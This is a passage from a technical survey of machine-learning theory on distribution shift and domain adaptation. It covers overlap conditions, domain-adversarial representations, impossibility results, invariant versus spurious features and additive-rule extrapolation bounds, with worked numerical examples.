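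The bound grows in proportion to n, while the bound for sparse rules grows only with log n. Choosing three coordinates out of 10,000 takes only about 37 bits, whereas choosing a direction means setting 10,000 real numbers. A better proof could not remove this linear growth, because rules with a single direction and a single threshold already have VC dimension of at least n. To see this, suppose there are n points, one on each axis at distance 1 from the origin, with any labels. A w with +1 in the positions of the points labeled 1, and −1 in the others, separates them.

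Going from 10,000 features to a million multiplies the bound on the number of examples needed to learn a direction by about 100, while sparse rules need only slightly more examples. With the constants from Blumer and colleagues, the bound for a half-space on the 150,528 numbers of a color photo is about 1.2 billion examples for 1% error. These bounds are loose, but they show how much weaker the guarantee becomes when nobody can say which coordinates are meaningful.

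### Learned representations

Directions in pixel space don't capture "cat" either, because no weighted sum of pixels corresponds to "cat". Neural networks compute their own features. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, and the last usually applies a linear rule to its input. The output of an intermediate layer is a representation of the network's input x, written φ(x). If φ is fixed in advance and f is a function of φ(x), the theorems apply with φ(x) in place of x, and the training and test distributions need to overlap only on the parts of the representation that f and h use. If φ discards information needed to determine the label, the theorems no longer apply.

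This possibility matters because a popular family of methods changes φ to create overlap, using labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), one part of the network predicts the label from φ(x), and another predicts whether φ(x) came from the training or the test distribution. Training adjusts φ to make the first prediction accurate and the second inaccurate. If this works perfectly, φ(x) has the same distribution in training and at test. The usual justification is the discrepancy bound, because the procedure reduces two of its terms, the training error and disc. The third term, λ, is now the lowest sum of training and test error that any rule based on φ(x) can achieve. Measuring λ requires test labels, and it may rise while the other two terms fall.

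Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which the weight ratio rises as far as possible. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The rule "1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2" is right about all of them. The map φ adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every test input. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so the weight ratio rises from 0 to 1. But label 1 now applies above 1/2 in training and below 1/2 in the test. Any rule based on φ(x) is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one of the two distributions. Its training and test errors add up to 100%, so a learner that reaches zero training error gets every test input wrong. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, because f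 is not a function of φ(x). The inputs −0.25 and 1.75 both go to 0.75 but have different labels.

A representation can fail in this way even if it only selects one of the original coordinates. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, consider a square centered on the origin, where the label is 1 if the second coordinate is positive. The training inputs fill the upper left and lower right quarters, and the test inputs fill the other two. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution in training and at test, and each predicts the training labels perfectly, so a method that minimizes training error plus mismatch gives both a perfect score. At test, the rule based on the second coordinate is always right, and the rule based on the first is always wrong. In the terms of Theorem 3, A contains both coordinates for the wrong rule,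 and the training and test inputs do not overlap on the pair. Matching φ(x) checks only the features that h uses, not those that f uses.

Perfect matching guarantees errors if the labels have different frequencies in the two distributions. Suppose that half the training photos but 90% of the test photos show dogs. If φ(x) has the same distribution in both, any rule based on it labels the same share q of photos "dog" in both. Its training error is at least the distance from q to 50%, and its test error at least the distance from q to 90%, so the two add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a looser lower bound that also covers approximate matching and gives about 7% here. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls methods of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

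Overlap is a weaker requirement than equality and doesn't have this problem. If φ(x) were just the animal, the weight ratio in the example would be 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A learner would then need roughly twice as many examples by the realizable bound, but nothing would force it to make errors.

Johansson and colleagues make a similar argument for requiring only that the training distribution cover the test distribution. They bound the test error by a sum of three terms. The first is the training error, reweighted to match the test distribution of φ(x). The second measures how much of the test distribution falls where training examples are too rare. The third is the error from discarding label information that matters more at test than in training. A learner can estimate the first two from data, but not the third. An invertible φ discards nothing, so the third term is 0, but it also can't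 increase the weight ratio, because every event in the new space has the same probability as the corresponding event in the old one. Any overlap that a representation gains therefore comes from information it discards, and without test labels a learner can't confirm that this information was irrelevant.

Their experiments with handwritten digits show both the promise and a drawback of matching. The training data were MNIST, a standard set of plain digits, and one test set was MNIST-M, which puts the digits on color photographs. The two sets don't overlap in pixel space. Earlier researchers had nevertheless reached test accuracy above 55% by ordinary training on the plain digits, above 80% by also using unlabeled test images, and above 95% when they had test labels. Some representation must therefore keep much of the information that identifies a digit while making the two sets overlap.

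Johansson and colleagues then removed some of the digits from the test data but not the training data. With plain digits in both sets, ordinary training already had all the overlap it needed, and the DANN got steadily worse as they removed more digits. On MNIST-M, the DANN helped at first but ended up no better than ordinary training. When they used test labels to fit a new classifier to the DANN's representation, it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labeled test data. The representation had kept most of the information about the digits, but matching had put some test digits where the training data had other labels.

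Zhao and colleagues also trained DANNs to transfer between the digit sets MNIST, USPS and SVHN. In all four transfers, test accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. This fits their theorem, since the frequencies of the digits differ between the sets, but the sets also differ in many other ways. The experiment that removes digits is better evidence because the researchers changed only the mix of digits.

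Bhattacharjee and colleagues require three properties of a feature map, but a learner with only training data can verify just one, that the map keeps the label information. With unlabeled test inputs, the learner can also check that the map brings every test input close to some training input. These two checks are enough if every map that passes both also brings training and test inputs close together only when they have the same best label. Zhao and colleagues' map and the first coordinate in Johansson and colleagues' square pass both checks but bring together training and test inputs with different best labels. In such cases, the learner needs some labeled test examples.

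A learner may need few labeled examples from the test distribution. In the square, one would show which coordinate to use, because the two rules disagree on every test point. In general, the number that Bhattacharjee and colleagues require grows with a measure of how rich the set of candidate maps is. For maps that select K of D coordinates, this measure is at most K log D, or about 40 for three coordinates out of 10,000. For linear maps, their bound on it is D², or 100 million for the same D. As in the theorems about subspace juntas, choosing among given coordinates is much easier than choosing among all directions.

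### Measuring overlap in a representation

Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, proposes measuring overlap directly with a feature overlap rate. This is the share of a test vector φ(x)'s squared length that remains after projection onto the subspace spanned by the training vectors, averaged over test inputs. It is 1 if all the test vectors lie in that subspace and 0 if they are all perpendicular to it. Gao measured it for six pairs of English-language tasks, in which a model trained on one task, such as recognizing paraphrases, provides the representation for another. The pair with the highest rate, 0.78, had the lowest error measure on the new task (0.209). The two pairs with the highest error measures (0.336 and 0.348) had rates of 0.61 and 0.63.

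Across the six pairs, the overlap rate has a correlation of −0.97 with this error measure. Gao concludes that standard distances between distributions do not explain the results. But the Wasserstein distance, which is one of them, has a correlation of 0.96 with the error measure in the same data, so six pairs are too few to show that overlap is the better predictor. Gao's theoretical bound also contains a mistake. It replaces √(1 − rate) with 1 − rate as if 1 − rate were larger, but at a rate of 0.78, √(1 − rate) is 0.47 and 1 − rate is 0.22.

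The overlap rate also measures something different from the weight ratio. If the training vectors span the whole space, the rate is 1 for any test data, including vectors far from every training vector. A high rate therefore doesn't establish overlap, though a low rate rules out good overlap on the whole representation, because test vectors outside the training subspace have probability 0 in training. The rate doesn't separate the parts of φ(x) that f and h use from the rest. Gao's setting is also easier than the one in the theorems, because the final classifier learns from labels for the new task.

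## Proofs that transfer fails when relevant features do not overlap

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves limits on transfer that apply to every learner, even one that also sees unlabeled inputs from the test distribution. The paper considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small discrepancy between the two input distributions, and a small λ, which means that some rule in the class has low error on both distributions. By the discrepancy bound, a small discrepancy and a small λ are together enough for transfer, but covariate shift plus only one of them is not.

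An example with 1,000 equally spaced points on a line, numbered in order, shows why a small λ is necessary. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the test inputs are the even-numbered points. The class contains threshold rules, which give label 1 to everything left of some position and 0 to the rest. Two such rules disagree on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even points in an interval differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is at most 1/500. But the even points might all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the learner's data are the same either way. Any prediction for a test point is right in one case and wrong in the other, so the learner's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. The weight ratio is 0 for every ε, so it reveals the problem, unlike the discrepancy.

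A small λ doesn't guarantee transfer either. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere. The test inputs all lie above 0.99, in between the training points, as in the previous example. If their label is 1, the rule that always returns 1 classifies all of them correctly and misclassifies 2% of the training inputs. If their label is 0, the threshold at 0.97 classifies all of them correctly and misclassifies 1% of the training inputs. In both cases λ is at most 0.02, so some rule is nearly perfect on both distributions, but the learner can't tell which rule it is.

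A popular remedy is to reweight the training examples to resemble the test inputs, which here means concentrating on the training points above 0.99, which have label 1. The reweighted learner then classifies every test input correctly if the test label is 1 and incorrectly if it is 0. Ordinary training, which sets the threshold at 0.97, gives the opposite results.

Ben-David and colleagues add that these examples do not require disjoint supports. Every test point could have a tiny probability under the training distribution, and for any fixed sample size, if that probability is small enough, the learner will almost certainly see none of these points during training. A useful guarantee therefore needs a bound on the weight ratio, not just a shared support.

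These results concern the worst case, where nothing favors either possibility. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead puts a probability distribution over the possible combinations of training distribution, test distribution and labeling rule, and averages the error over them. It proves that the learner's remaining uncertainty about the test labels, measured as entropy, sets a lower bound on this average. If the even points are equally likely to be all 0 or all 1, the average error is 50% whatever the learner does. If "all 0" has probability 99%, predicting 0 gives an expected error of 1%. Without overlap, the achievable error therefore depends on how much probability the learner assigns to each alternative beforehand, which is Goodman's problem again.

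### Large samples despite good overlap

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that learning can require enormous samples even when the distributions overlap well. Their assumptions, which Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, set out in full, look very favorable. The set X of possible inputs is finite, the labeling rule stays the same, and every input is at least half as likely in training as at test. The class contains only the rules "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is right about every test input. A single labeled test example would settle which. But with only labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ (where ε + δ < 1/2) if their total number is below

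√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| ).

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the true rule labels half the inputs 1 and the other half 0, with no pattern. Training inputs are drawn uniformly from all of X, and test inputs are drawn uniformly from only one of the halves. To find out which half, the learner needs an input that appears in both the test sample and the labeled training sample. As in the birthday problem, this overlap typically takes about √|X| draws. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 940,000 examples with 40 binary features, where X has about 1.1 trillion members, and about 10¹⁵ examples with 100 binary features.

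The problem remains even if labels must vary smoothly. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube, and inputs with different labels are at least 1/L apart, (L + 1)^d replaces |X| in the bound. For L = 3 and d = 20, the bound is again about 940,000.

This is consistent with Theorem 2 of Aaronson and colleagues, where a weight ratio of 1/2 only doubles the accuracy that the learner needs in training, because the class in that theorem contains the true rule. In Ben-David and Urner's setting, the class contains a rule that is right about the test inputs, but the true rule on all of X may have no pattern. Ben-David (2012) makes the same distinction in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. Given good overlap, ordinary learning is enough if the class contains a perfect rule for the training distribution. If the class is only known to contain a perfect rule for the test distribution, the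 learner may need a great many test inputs. Good overlap is therefore useful only when the true rule is also simple, for example because it depends on a few features.

Transfer can fail with as few as three inputs when the learner's class of classifiers doesn't contain the true rule. Redko and colleagues describe a case from Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner in which the two ends of a line segment have label 1 and the middle has label 0. No half-space classifies all three inputs correctly. Each input has probability 1/3 in training. At test, the middle and one of the ends have probability 1/2 each, so the weight ratio is 2/3, and some half-space classifies both correctly. But a learner that must choose a half-space without seeing any test inputs can't determine which end will occur. Its half-space misclassifies at least one of the three inputs, so its error is at least 50% on one of the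 two possible test distributions.

Unlabeled test inputs solve this problem, and Ben-David and Urner show that such inputs can solve it more generally. Their algorithm discards labeled training examples from regions where no test input has appeared, then fits a classifier from the class to the remaining examples. The number of labels it needs depends on the VC dimension in the usual way, but the number of unlabeled inputs still grows with the size of X.

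### Overlap on invariant and spurious features

These results treat each input as a single point and don't distinguish overlap on some features from overlap on others. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) makes that distinction. The learner has labeled data from several training distributions, or environments, such as photos from different countries. Each input is an invertible linear mixture of invariant features z_inv and spurious features z_spu. The label is 1 if w\* · z_inv ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, except that noise flips it with probability q < 1/2. The weights w\* and the noise level q are the same in every environment, but the distributions of the features may change in any way. Given z_inv, the spurious features add no information about the label, although they may be correlated with it. The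 learner succeeds if its error is q, the lowest possible, in every environment that the assumptions allow.

Their Theorem 2 concerns invariant features that may take new values at test. If the training values of z_inv are bounded and there is a gap between them and the true boundary, the hyperplane where w\* · z_inv = 0, then every deterministic algorithm fails in some environment. In two dimensions, the training inputs form two clouds with an empty strip between them, and the true boundary is a line through the strip. Tilting this line slightly, without touching either cloud, gives a second line that fits the training data just as well. But the two lines move apart further out, and they give different labels to inputs in the wedge between them.

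For example, let q = 0, and suppose that in training z₁ is between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, while z₂ is between −1 and 1. The rules "z₁ > 0" and "z₁ + z₂/2 > 0" agree on all such inputs, because z₂/2 is never large enough to change the sign. At the point (1, −3), the first rule gives label 1 and the second gives label 0. If all test inputs are close to this point, a learner that picks either rule mislabels every one of them when the other rule is true. More training environments don't help if they also contain no inputs on which the two rules disagree.

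The theorem rules out a guarantee, but how badly a given classifier does depends on where the test inputs are. Every line z₁ + cz₂ = 0 with c between 0 and 1 fits the training data. If the first rule is true, about 9% of these lines misclassify the point (1, −1.1), and about 67% misclassify (1, −3). Many lines fit because the training data leave a gap around the boundary. If training inputs came right up to the boundary along some stretch of it, only one line would fit. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes overlap and a known parametric form of the labeling rule as the two alternative bases for guarantees. In linear regression, where the learner predicts a number, the known form can be enough without overlap. In Ahuja and colleagues' classification problem, the learner also knows that the rule is linear, but labels of 0 and 1 on either side of a gap don't determine which linear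 rule it is.

### An example with two binary features

To study the spurious features, Ahuja and colleagues use an example in which x_inv is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the label equals x_inv. A second feature, x_spu, equals x_inv with probability p, where p is above 1/2 in training and may vary between environments. The learner considers classifiers that return 1 when

w_inv · (x_inv − ½) + w_spu · (x_spu − ½) ≥ 0.

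Both brackets are either ½ or −½, so every classifier with w_inv > |w_spu| correctly classifies all four combinations of the two features. Infinitely many classifiers therefore have zero training error, and nearly all of them use the spurious feature. Comparing environments doesn't distinguish them either. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which relies on such comparisons, searches for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every training environment. All these classifiers meet that condition, because a classifier with no errors is the best possible in every environment.

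What happens at test depends on which features overlap, as their Theorem 3 shows for the general model.

Ordinary training succeeds if the invariant and spurious features overlap jointly, even if the classifier it produces uses spurious features. Suppose p is 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test, so mismatched pairs go from 10% of the data to 90%. The classifier with w_inv = 1 and w_spu = 0.5 still makes no mistakes. The weight ratio on the pair is 1/9, which also satisfies the condition in Aaronson and colleagues' Theorem 4.

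Suppose the invariant features overlap but the spurious features take new values. Then every classifier that uses a spurious feature fails in some environment, and ordinary training may return such a classifier. For example, with the same weights as before, if x_inv is 0 and x_spu is 4 at test time, the score is −0.5 + 1.75 = 1.25, so the classifier returns 1 instead of 0. In the notation of the earlier theorems, Feat(f) overlaps but Feat(h) does not.

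If the invariant features themselves take new values, Theorem 2 applies and nothing is guaranteed.

Theorem 3 doesn't cover spurious features that overlap on their own but not jointly with the invariant ones. Ordinary training can fail in that case too, as in the earlier example of indoor dogs and outdoor cats. Ahuja and colleagues' overlap conditions compare only supports, so their theorems describe what happens with unlimited data and don't give the number of samples needed.

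Later work often assumes overlap on the relevant features. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) studies the classification of graphs such as molecules. It assumes that a classifier can work if the part of the graph that determines the label lies within the training support. For a molecule, this could mean that the functional group responsible for a chemical property also appeared in training. The paper also claims that this part will stay within the support in any new environment. That is a much stronger claim, because a new set of compounds may contain groups that no training molecule had.

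### Repair by an entropy penalty

When only the spurious features lack overlap, a good classifier is among those that fit the training data, and the learner needs a way to choose it. Ahuja and colleagues take the classifiers with the lowest possible training error and choose the one whose score has the lowest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. In the binary example with p = 0.9, the two features together have an entropy of about 1.47 bits, while x_inv alone has 1 bit. x_spu alone also has 1 bit, but a rule that relies on it is wrong 10% of the time, so the method favors x_inv.

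Their Theorem 4 extends this to the linear model. It keeps the assumptions that the invariant features overlap and that their training values are bounded and leave a gap. It adds that in training

z_spu = M · z_inv + noise,

where M is a fixed matrix and the noise is continuous, bounded and zero on average. Take a classifier that fits the training data and uses z_spu. For any fixed z_inv, its score varies with the noise but always stays on the correct side of the threshold, so its average is on the correct side too. Replacing z_spu by its average, M · z_inv, therefore gives a classifier that fits equally well and uses only the invariant features. Its score has lower entropy because the noise is gone. The classifier with the lowest entropy thus can't use spurious features, and since the invariant features overlap, it is also right at test.

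The assumption about noise excludes frozen features, which never vary in the training data. The penalty can't remove these features, though a preference for sparse rules can. For example, if the corner pixel y is 0 in every training photo, then cy is always 0, so the score s + cy has the same entropy for every c.

The penalty can also favor a spurious feature that depends on the noisy label. Suppose the label is x₁ XOR x₂, with 10% of labels reversed, and a third feature matches this noisy label 95% of the time in training. The third feature gives a lower training error than x₁ and x₂ together, and its entropy is 1 bit rather than 2. For such cases, Ahuja and colleagues combine the penalty with IRM, which can reject the third feature if its reliability varies between training environments.

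They tested the methods on the linear unit tests, a set of small synthetic problems. In Example 2, the invariant features contain all the information about the label that the input provides. With three training environments, the test error was 0.42 for ordinary training, 0.45 for IRM and 0.00 for ordinary training with the entropy penalty. A comparison model trained on data with shuffled spurious features also had an error of 0.00. With six environments, ordinary training still had an error of 0.37, and the penalty reduced it to 0.02.

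The penalty combined with IRM did less well than the theory suggests. Its error on Example 2 was 0.00 with three environments but 0.43 with six, although Theorem 4 covers this method too. The theorem describes exact solutions, whereas the experiments used approximate penalties that need tuning. In Example 3, where the invariant features contain only part of the information about the label, every method had an error of 0.48 or 0.49 with three environments. These problems were designed to isolate particular failures, so the results are good evidence that the penalty can work as described, but not that real data satisfy its assumptions.

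Even without the penalty, a classifier may gradually stop using a spurious feature as it trains. In the binary example, Ahuja and colleagues prove that gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, eventually brings |w_spu|/w_inv down to 0, but very slowly. For p = 0.9, they give a case in which the ratio is still at least 0.09 when training with the penalty has brought it below 0.001. At a ratio of 0.09, the classifier makes mistakes only if x_spu is more than about 5.6 away from ½, which is far outside the training range.

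### Many relevant features

Combined shifts in several features also cause difficulty in causal inference, where statisticians compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. They adjust for covariates, such as age and blood pressure, and need both groups to contain people of every kind. A common condition, strict overlap, requires the probability of treatment to be between η and 1 − η whatever a person's covariates. If half of all people receive the treatment and η is 0.1, no combination of covariates is more than nine times as common in one group as in the other.

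D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove that strict overlap limits the average difference between the groups' covariate means, and that the limit tightens as the number of covariates grows. For independent binary covariates, the log of the ratio for a whole combination is the sum of the logs for the separate covariates, and its average over the treated group can't exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. By a standard inequality, a covariate whose frequency differs by Δ between the groups contributes at least 2Δ² to that average. The average difference is therefore at most about 10 percentage points with 100 covariates, and at most about 1 percentage point with 10,000. A few covariates can still differ a lot if most hardly differ.

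*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that including more covariates makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but also makes treatment more predictable, and so makes overlap less plausible. A user who doesn't know a classifier's relevant features faces the same trade-off when choosing which features to include in A.

Even small shifts add up when there are many features. Suppose that each of k independent binary features equals 1 with probability 0.5 in training and 0.6 at test. The combination in which all of them are 1 is 1.2^k times as likely at test as in training. This factor is about 6 for k = 10 and about 80 million for k = 100. (Independence matters here, because a hundred copies of one feature would still give a factor of only 1.2.)

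The weight ratio ρ(ε) is less strict because it ignores events with test probability below ε. For k = 100, the all-ones combination has a test probability below 10⁻²², so a learner that tolerates 1% error can ignore it. A typical test input has about 60 ones, and any particular combination with 60 ones is only about 7.5 times as likely at test as in training. The inputs with the most ones, grouped until their total test probability reaches ε, determine ρ(ε), which is about 1/190 at ε = 0.1 and about 1/1,100 at ε = 0.01. More data could make up for either ratio if the labels are perfect and the class is simple enough. But with 1,000 such features, the probability that at least 600 are 1 is about one half at test and less than one in five billion in training, so even ρ(0.5) is below one in two billion.

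## Theorems in which known structure replaces overlap

Two distinct points determine a straight line. Suppose a taxi fare is a fixed charge plus a constant rate per mile. If a 1-mile trip costs $5 and a 3-mile trip costs $9, the fixed charge is $3, the rate is $2 per mile, and a 40-mile trip costs $83. The weight ratio between these training trips and a test set of 40-mile trips is 0, but the prediction is right because the learner correctly assumes that the fare is linear. The basis for that assumption has to come from outside the data. If the rate changes after 20 miles, the prediction is wrong, and no number of trips under 20 miles would reveal the change.

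When the data are noisy, distance makes the prediction less precise. If each fare has a random error of about $1, the prediction from these two trips is typically off by about $27. With 10,000 trips of each length, it is off by about 27 cents. More data can therefore make up for distance, even though the weight ratio is still 0.

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, describe the condition that replaces overlap for linear rules with several features. The mean square of every weighted sum of the features must be at most τ times as large at test as in training. Because the learned rule and the true one are both linear, their difference is also a weighted sum of the features, so the mean squared difference between them is at most τ times as large at test as in training.

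For example, suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 in training and −0.9 at test. The worst combination is x₁ − x₂, whose variance is 0.2 in training and 3.8 at test, so τ = 3.8/0.2 = 19. If the two features are always equal in training, x₁ − x₂ never varies in training and τ is infinite, so duplicated features are a problem for linear regression too. A learner with unlabeled test inputs can estimate τ, but it can check that the rule is linear only where it has labeled data.

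Class labels carry less information than real-valued outputs. Suppose the true classifier is a threshold on a line, and the training inputs all lie either below 1, with label 0, or above 2, with label 1. An input at 1,000 must then have label 1, but an input at 1.5 could have either label, because the threshold may lie anywhere between 1 and 2. With two or more features, a gap between the classes also leaves the angle of the boundary undetermined, as in Ahuja and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

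Even in regression, knowing only that a neural network can represent the rule does not guarantee correct predictions away from the training data. Dong and Ma show that if some test inputs lie at least a fixed distance from all the training inputs, a two-layer network of rectified linear units can return 0 on every training input and arbitrarily large values on some of those test inputs. Adding this network to a correct one leaves the predictions on the training inputs unchanged but makes some test predictions arbitrarily wrong. In practice, training favors some of the networks that fit the data over others. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that trained networks of this type quickly become linear as inputs move away from the origin in any direction. They therefore miss most nonlinear rules far from the training data, but they can learn a linear rule if the training data are diverse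 enough.

### Additive rules and new combinations

Dong and Ma's main results are about rules of the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂),

where f₁ and f₂ may be any functions at all. The learner must know that the two features don't interact. In return, training and test need to overlap only on each feature separately, and the combinations may be new. Their example is a model that predicts lightning storms from temperature and rainfall. On the west coast of the United States the rainy season is also the cold season, while on the east coast the two go together much less. The individual temperatures and amounts of rain are similar on both coasts.

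In this small invented case, the numbers are storm scores from the training data, and a question mark means the combination never occurred in training.

| | Dry | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold** | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **Mild** | 3 | 5 | ? |
| **Hot** | 6 | ? | ? |

On cold days, heavy rain scores 1 more than light rain. If the rule is additive, the same is true on mild days, so mild days with heavy rain score 6. On mild days, light rain scores 2 more than dry weather. The same difference on cold and hot days means that cold dry days score 1 and hot days with light rain score 8. Hot days with heavy rain then score 9. The five seen cells therefore determine the four unseen ones, even though the weight ratio on the pair is 0 for a test set that contains only unseen cells.

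This works because the seen cells form a connected chain. If we draw a point for each row and column, and join a row to a column whenever the training data contain that cell, the chain runs from heavy rain to cold, light rain, mild, dry and hot. Without the cell for mild days with light rain, the chain breaks in two. We can then add 10 to the effect of cold and subtract 10 from the effects of light and heavy rain without changing any seen score. This raises the prediction for cold dry days by 10, so the training data no longer determine that prediction.

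Dong and Ma's Theorem 3.1 turns this into a bound. With errors measured as mean squared differences from the true rule,

test error ≤ (2/λ₂) · (largest marginal ratio) · training error.

The marginal ratio is how common a value of one feature is at test divided by how common it is in training. The eigenvalue λ₂ comes from a matrix built from the training probabilities. It is 0 if the graph is disconnected and small if only a few rare cells keep it connected. If the five seen cells are equally common in training and the four unseen ones equally common at test, λ₂ is about 0.19 and the largest marginal ratio is 2.5, so test error is at most about 26 times training error. The exact worst case for this table is about 14 times. Much of that increase comes from hot days with heavy rain. Their prediction adds and subtracts all five seen scores, so an error of 0.1 in each can grow to 0.5.

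For normally distributed features with the same marginals in training and at test, the factor is d/λ, where d is the number of features and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, this gives 2/0.1 = 20, only slightly more than the 19 for linear rules, even though f₁ and f₂ can now have any shape. Another version allows arbitrary interactions within each of two groups of features, but requires each group as a whole to have the same distribution in training and at test.

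Dong and Ma also ran a simulation in which the true rule was additive. A network with the additive form had an error of 0.00100 in training and 0.00118 at test. An unrestricted network that could represent all the same rules did about as well in training, with 0.00105, but its test error was 0.01235, roughly ten times the additive network's. When the true rule is not additive, assuming additivity can lead to large test errors, because the bound also multiplies the mean squared misfit of the best additive rule. With the factor of 26 from the weather table, it multiplies that misfit by more than 200.

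A learner can check most of the other conditions, using the training data to see whether the graph is connected and unlabeled test inputs to estimate the marginal ratios one feature at a time. Additivity is harder to check, and in the weather table it is impossible, because an additive rule can fit any five numbers in the observed cells. A sixth cell, such as mild days with heavy rain, would complete a rectangle with three others and allow one check, but an interaction could still appear only in the cells that remain unseen.

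In the photo examples, if all dogs are indoors and all cats outdoors, the theorem's graph has two separate pieces. Adding outdoor dogs to the training data would connect them, and if the label is additive, the learner could then label indoor cats without having seen any. The yellow pixel is still a problem, because a value that never occurs in training is an isolated point in the graph.

These theorems concern numerical predictions, and Dong and Ma leave classification as an open question. Classification is harder because the labels don't show the sizes of the features' effects, which the learner in the weather example could read off directly. Suppose there are two binary features, the label is 1 when an additive score is positive, and training contains every combination except the one where both features are 1. If the label is 0 when both features are 0, and turning on either one changes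 it to 1, then turning on both must also give 1. But if only the first feature changes the label, the second may lower the score by a little or a lot, so the label for the missing combination could be 0 or 1.

### When one part of the rule is simpler

Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, also study additive rules, but in a setting where the combinations overlap weakly. Let x₁ be a feature whose part of the rule comes from a simple class of functions, and x₂ one whose part comes from a rich class. Let ν be the largest ratio of test to training probability over all events that involve the pair, and ν₂ the largest over events that involve x₂ alone. These are upside-down weight ratios, so large values mean poor overlap. The standard bound, with error again measured as the mean squared difference from the true rule, is

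test error ≤ ν · training error.

Simchowitz and colleagues improve on it by splitting the training error in two. The learner can't identify f₁ and f₂ exactly. It could add 3 to one and subtract 3 from the other, for example, and predict just as well. More generally, if the features are correlated, the learned f₂ can compensate for whatever part of the error in f₁ is predictable from x₂. So they move that part over to the x₂ side. What is left of the error in f₁ averages to zero for each value of x₂, so in training it is uncorrelated with the error on the x₂ side, and the two mean squares add up to the whole training error. At test, the first piece still depends on both features and can grow by a factor of ν, but the second depends only on x₂ and can grow by at most ν₂. This gives

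test error ≤ 2 · (ν · error of the simple part + ν₂ · training error).

Suppose that ν is 100, ν₂ is 2, and the training error is 0.01, and that the simple part contributes 0.0001 of that 0.01. The standard bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0, and the new bound is 2 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.06. If the simple part instead contributes half of the training error, the new bound is 1.04, slightly worse than the standard one. The gain therefore depends on learning the simple part much more accurately than the rest.

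Their main theorem gives conditions under which ordinary training does this. The richness of the second class affects the error of the simple part only through the square of a learning rate. Ignoring constants, for one very rich class the overall error with 10,000 examples is about 0.1, but the class adds only about 0.01 to the error of the simple part. The theorem requires the rich class to contain the compensating functions that the split relies on. This holds if the features are independent in training and the class allows adding constants, or if both parts are linear and the features are jointly normal.

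If f₁ is linear, the joint overlap isn't needed. A ratio of mean squares, like the τ of linear regression, can replace ν. This ratio may be finite even when ν is infinite, for example when x₁ takes only a few separate values in training but any value in between at test.

A user can estimate ν and ν₂ at least roughly from unlabeled test inputs. The error of the simple part is harder to measure because it depends on the true f₁. In their experiments, Simchowitz and colleagues therefore treat a feature as simpler if a network has lower error on a task that involves it, without any shift. They then shift one feature at a time and compare the loss of performance. Shifting the simpler feature did less damage in an additive regression task, in satellite images, and in the Waterbirds photos, where the background was simpler than the type of bird. They also trained networks on photos of celebrities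 to predict whether a person was bald or had big lips, and in another version whether exactly one of these was true. Shifts in baldness, the easier attribute to recognize, did less harm. A simulated robot arm performed better with a wider range of object masses than with a wider range of joint damping, the more complex feature.

The results are consistent across very different tasks, but outside the regression task they support the theorem only loosely. An "exactly one" label isn't additive, and it is hard to compare the size of a change in mass with that of a change in damping. In the bird photos, changing the mix of bird types also changes how often each label occurs, while changing the mix of backgrounds doesn't have to.

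### The expansion function

*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) restricts how features may change from one environment to another, whereas additivity restricts the true rule. The learner has labeled data from several training environments, and the goal is low error in the worst environment of a larger set. A feature here is any number that a network computes from the input. Its variation is the largest distance between its distributions in any two environments, among inputs that share a label. Its informativeness measures how much its distribution differs between labels.

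An expansion function s limits how much the variation can grow. For every feature whose informativeness is at least some δ,

variation over all environments ≤ s(variation over the training environments).

The function must be increasing, and s(v) must approach 0 as v does. For example, if s(v) = 3v, an informative feature with a variation of 0.05 in training has a variation of at most 0.15 anywhere. Ye and colleagues call a problem learnable if such a function exists. They prove a bound for classifiers that apply a linear rule to their features. If v is now the largest variation of any normalized linear combination of those features, the worst error over all environments exceeds the worst training error by at most a constant times s(v). They also construct problems in which the gap for the best classifier is at least a constant times s(v), so in general the bound can't be much better.

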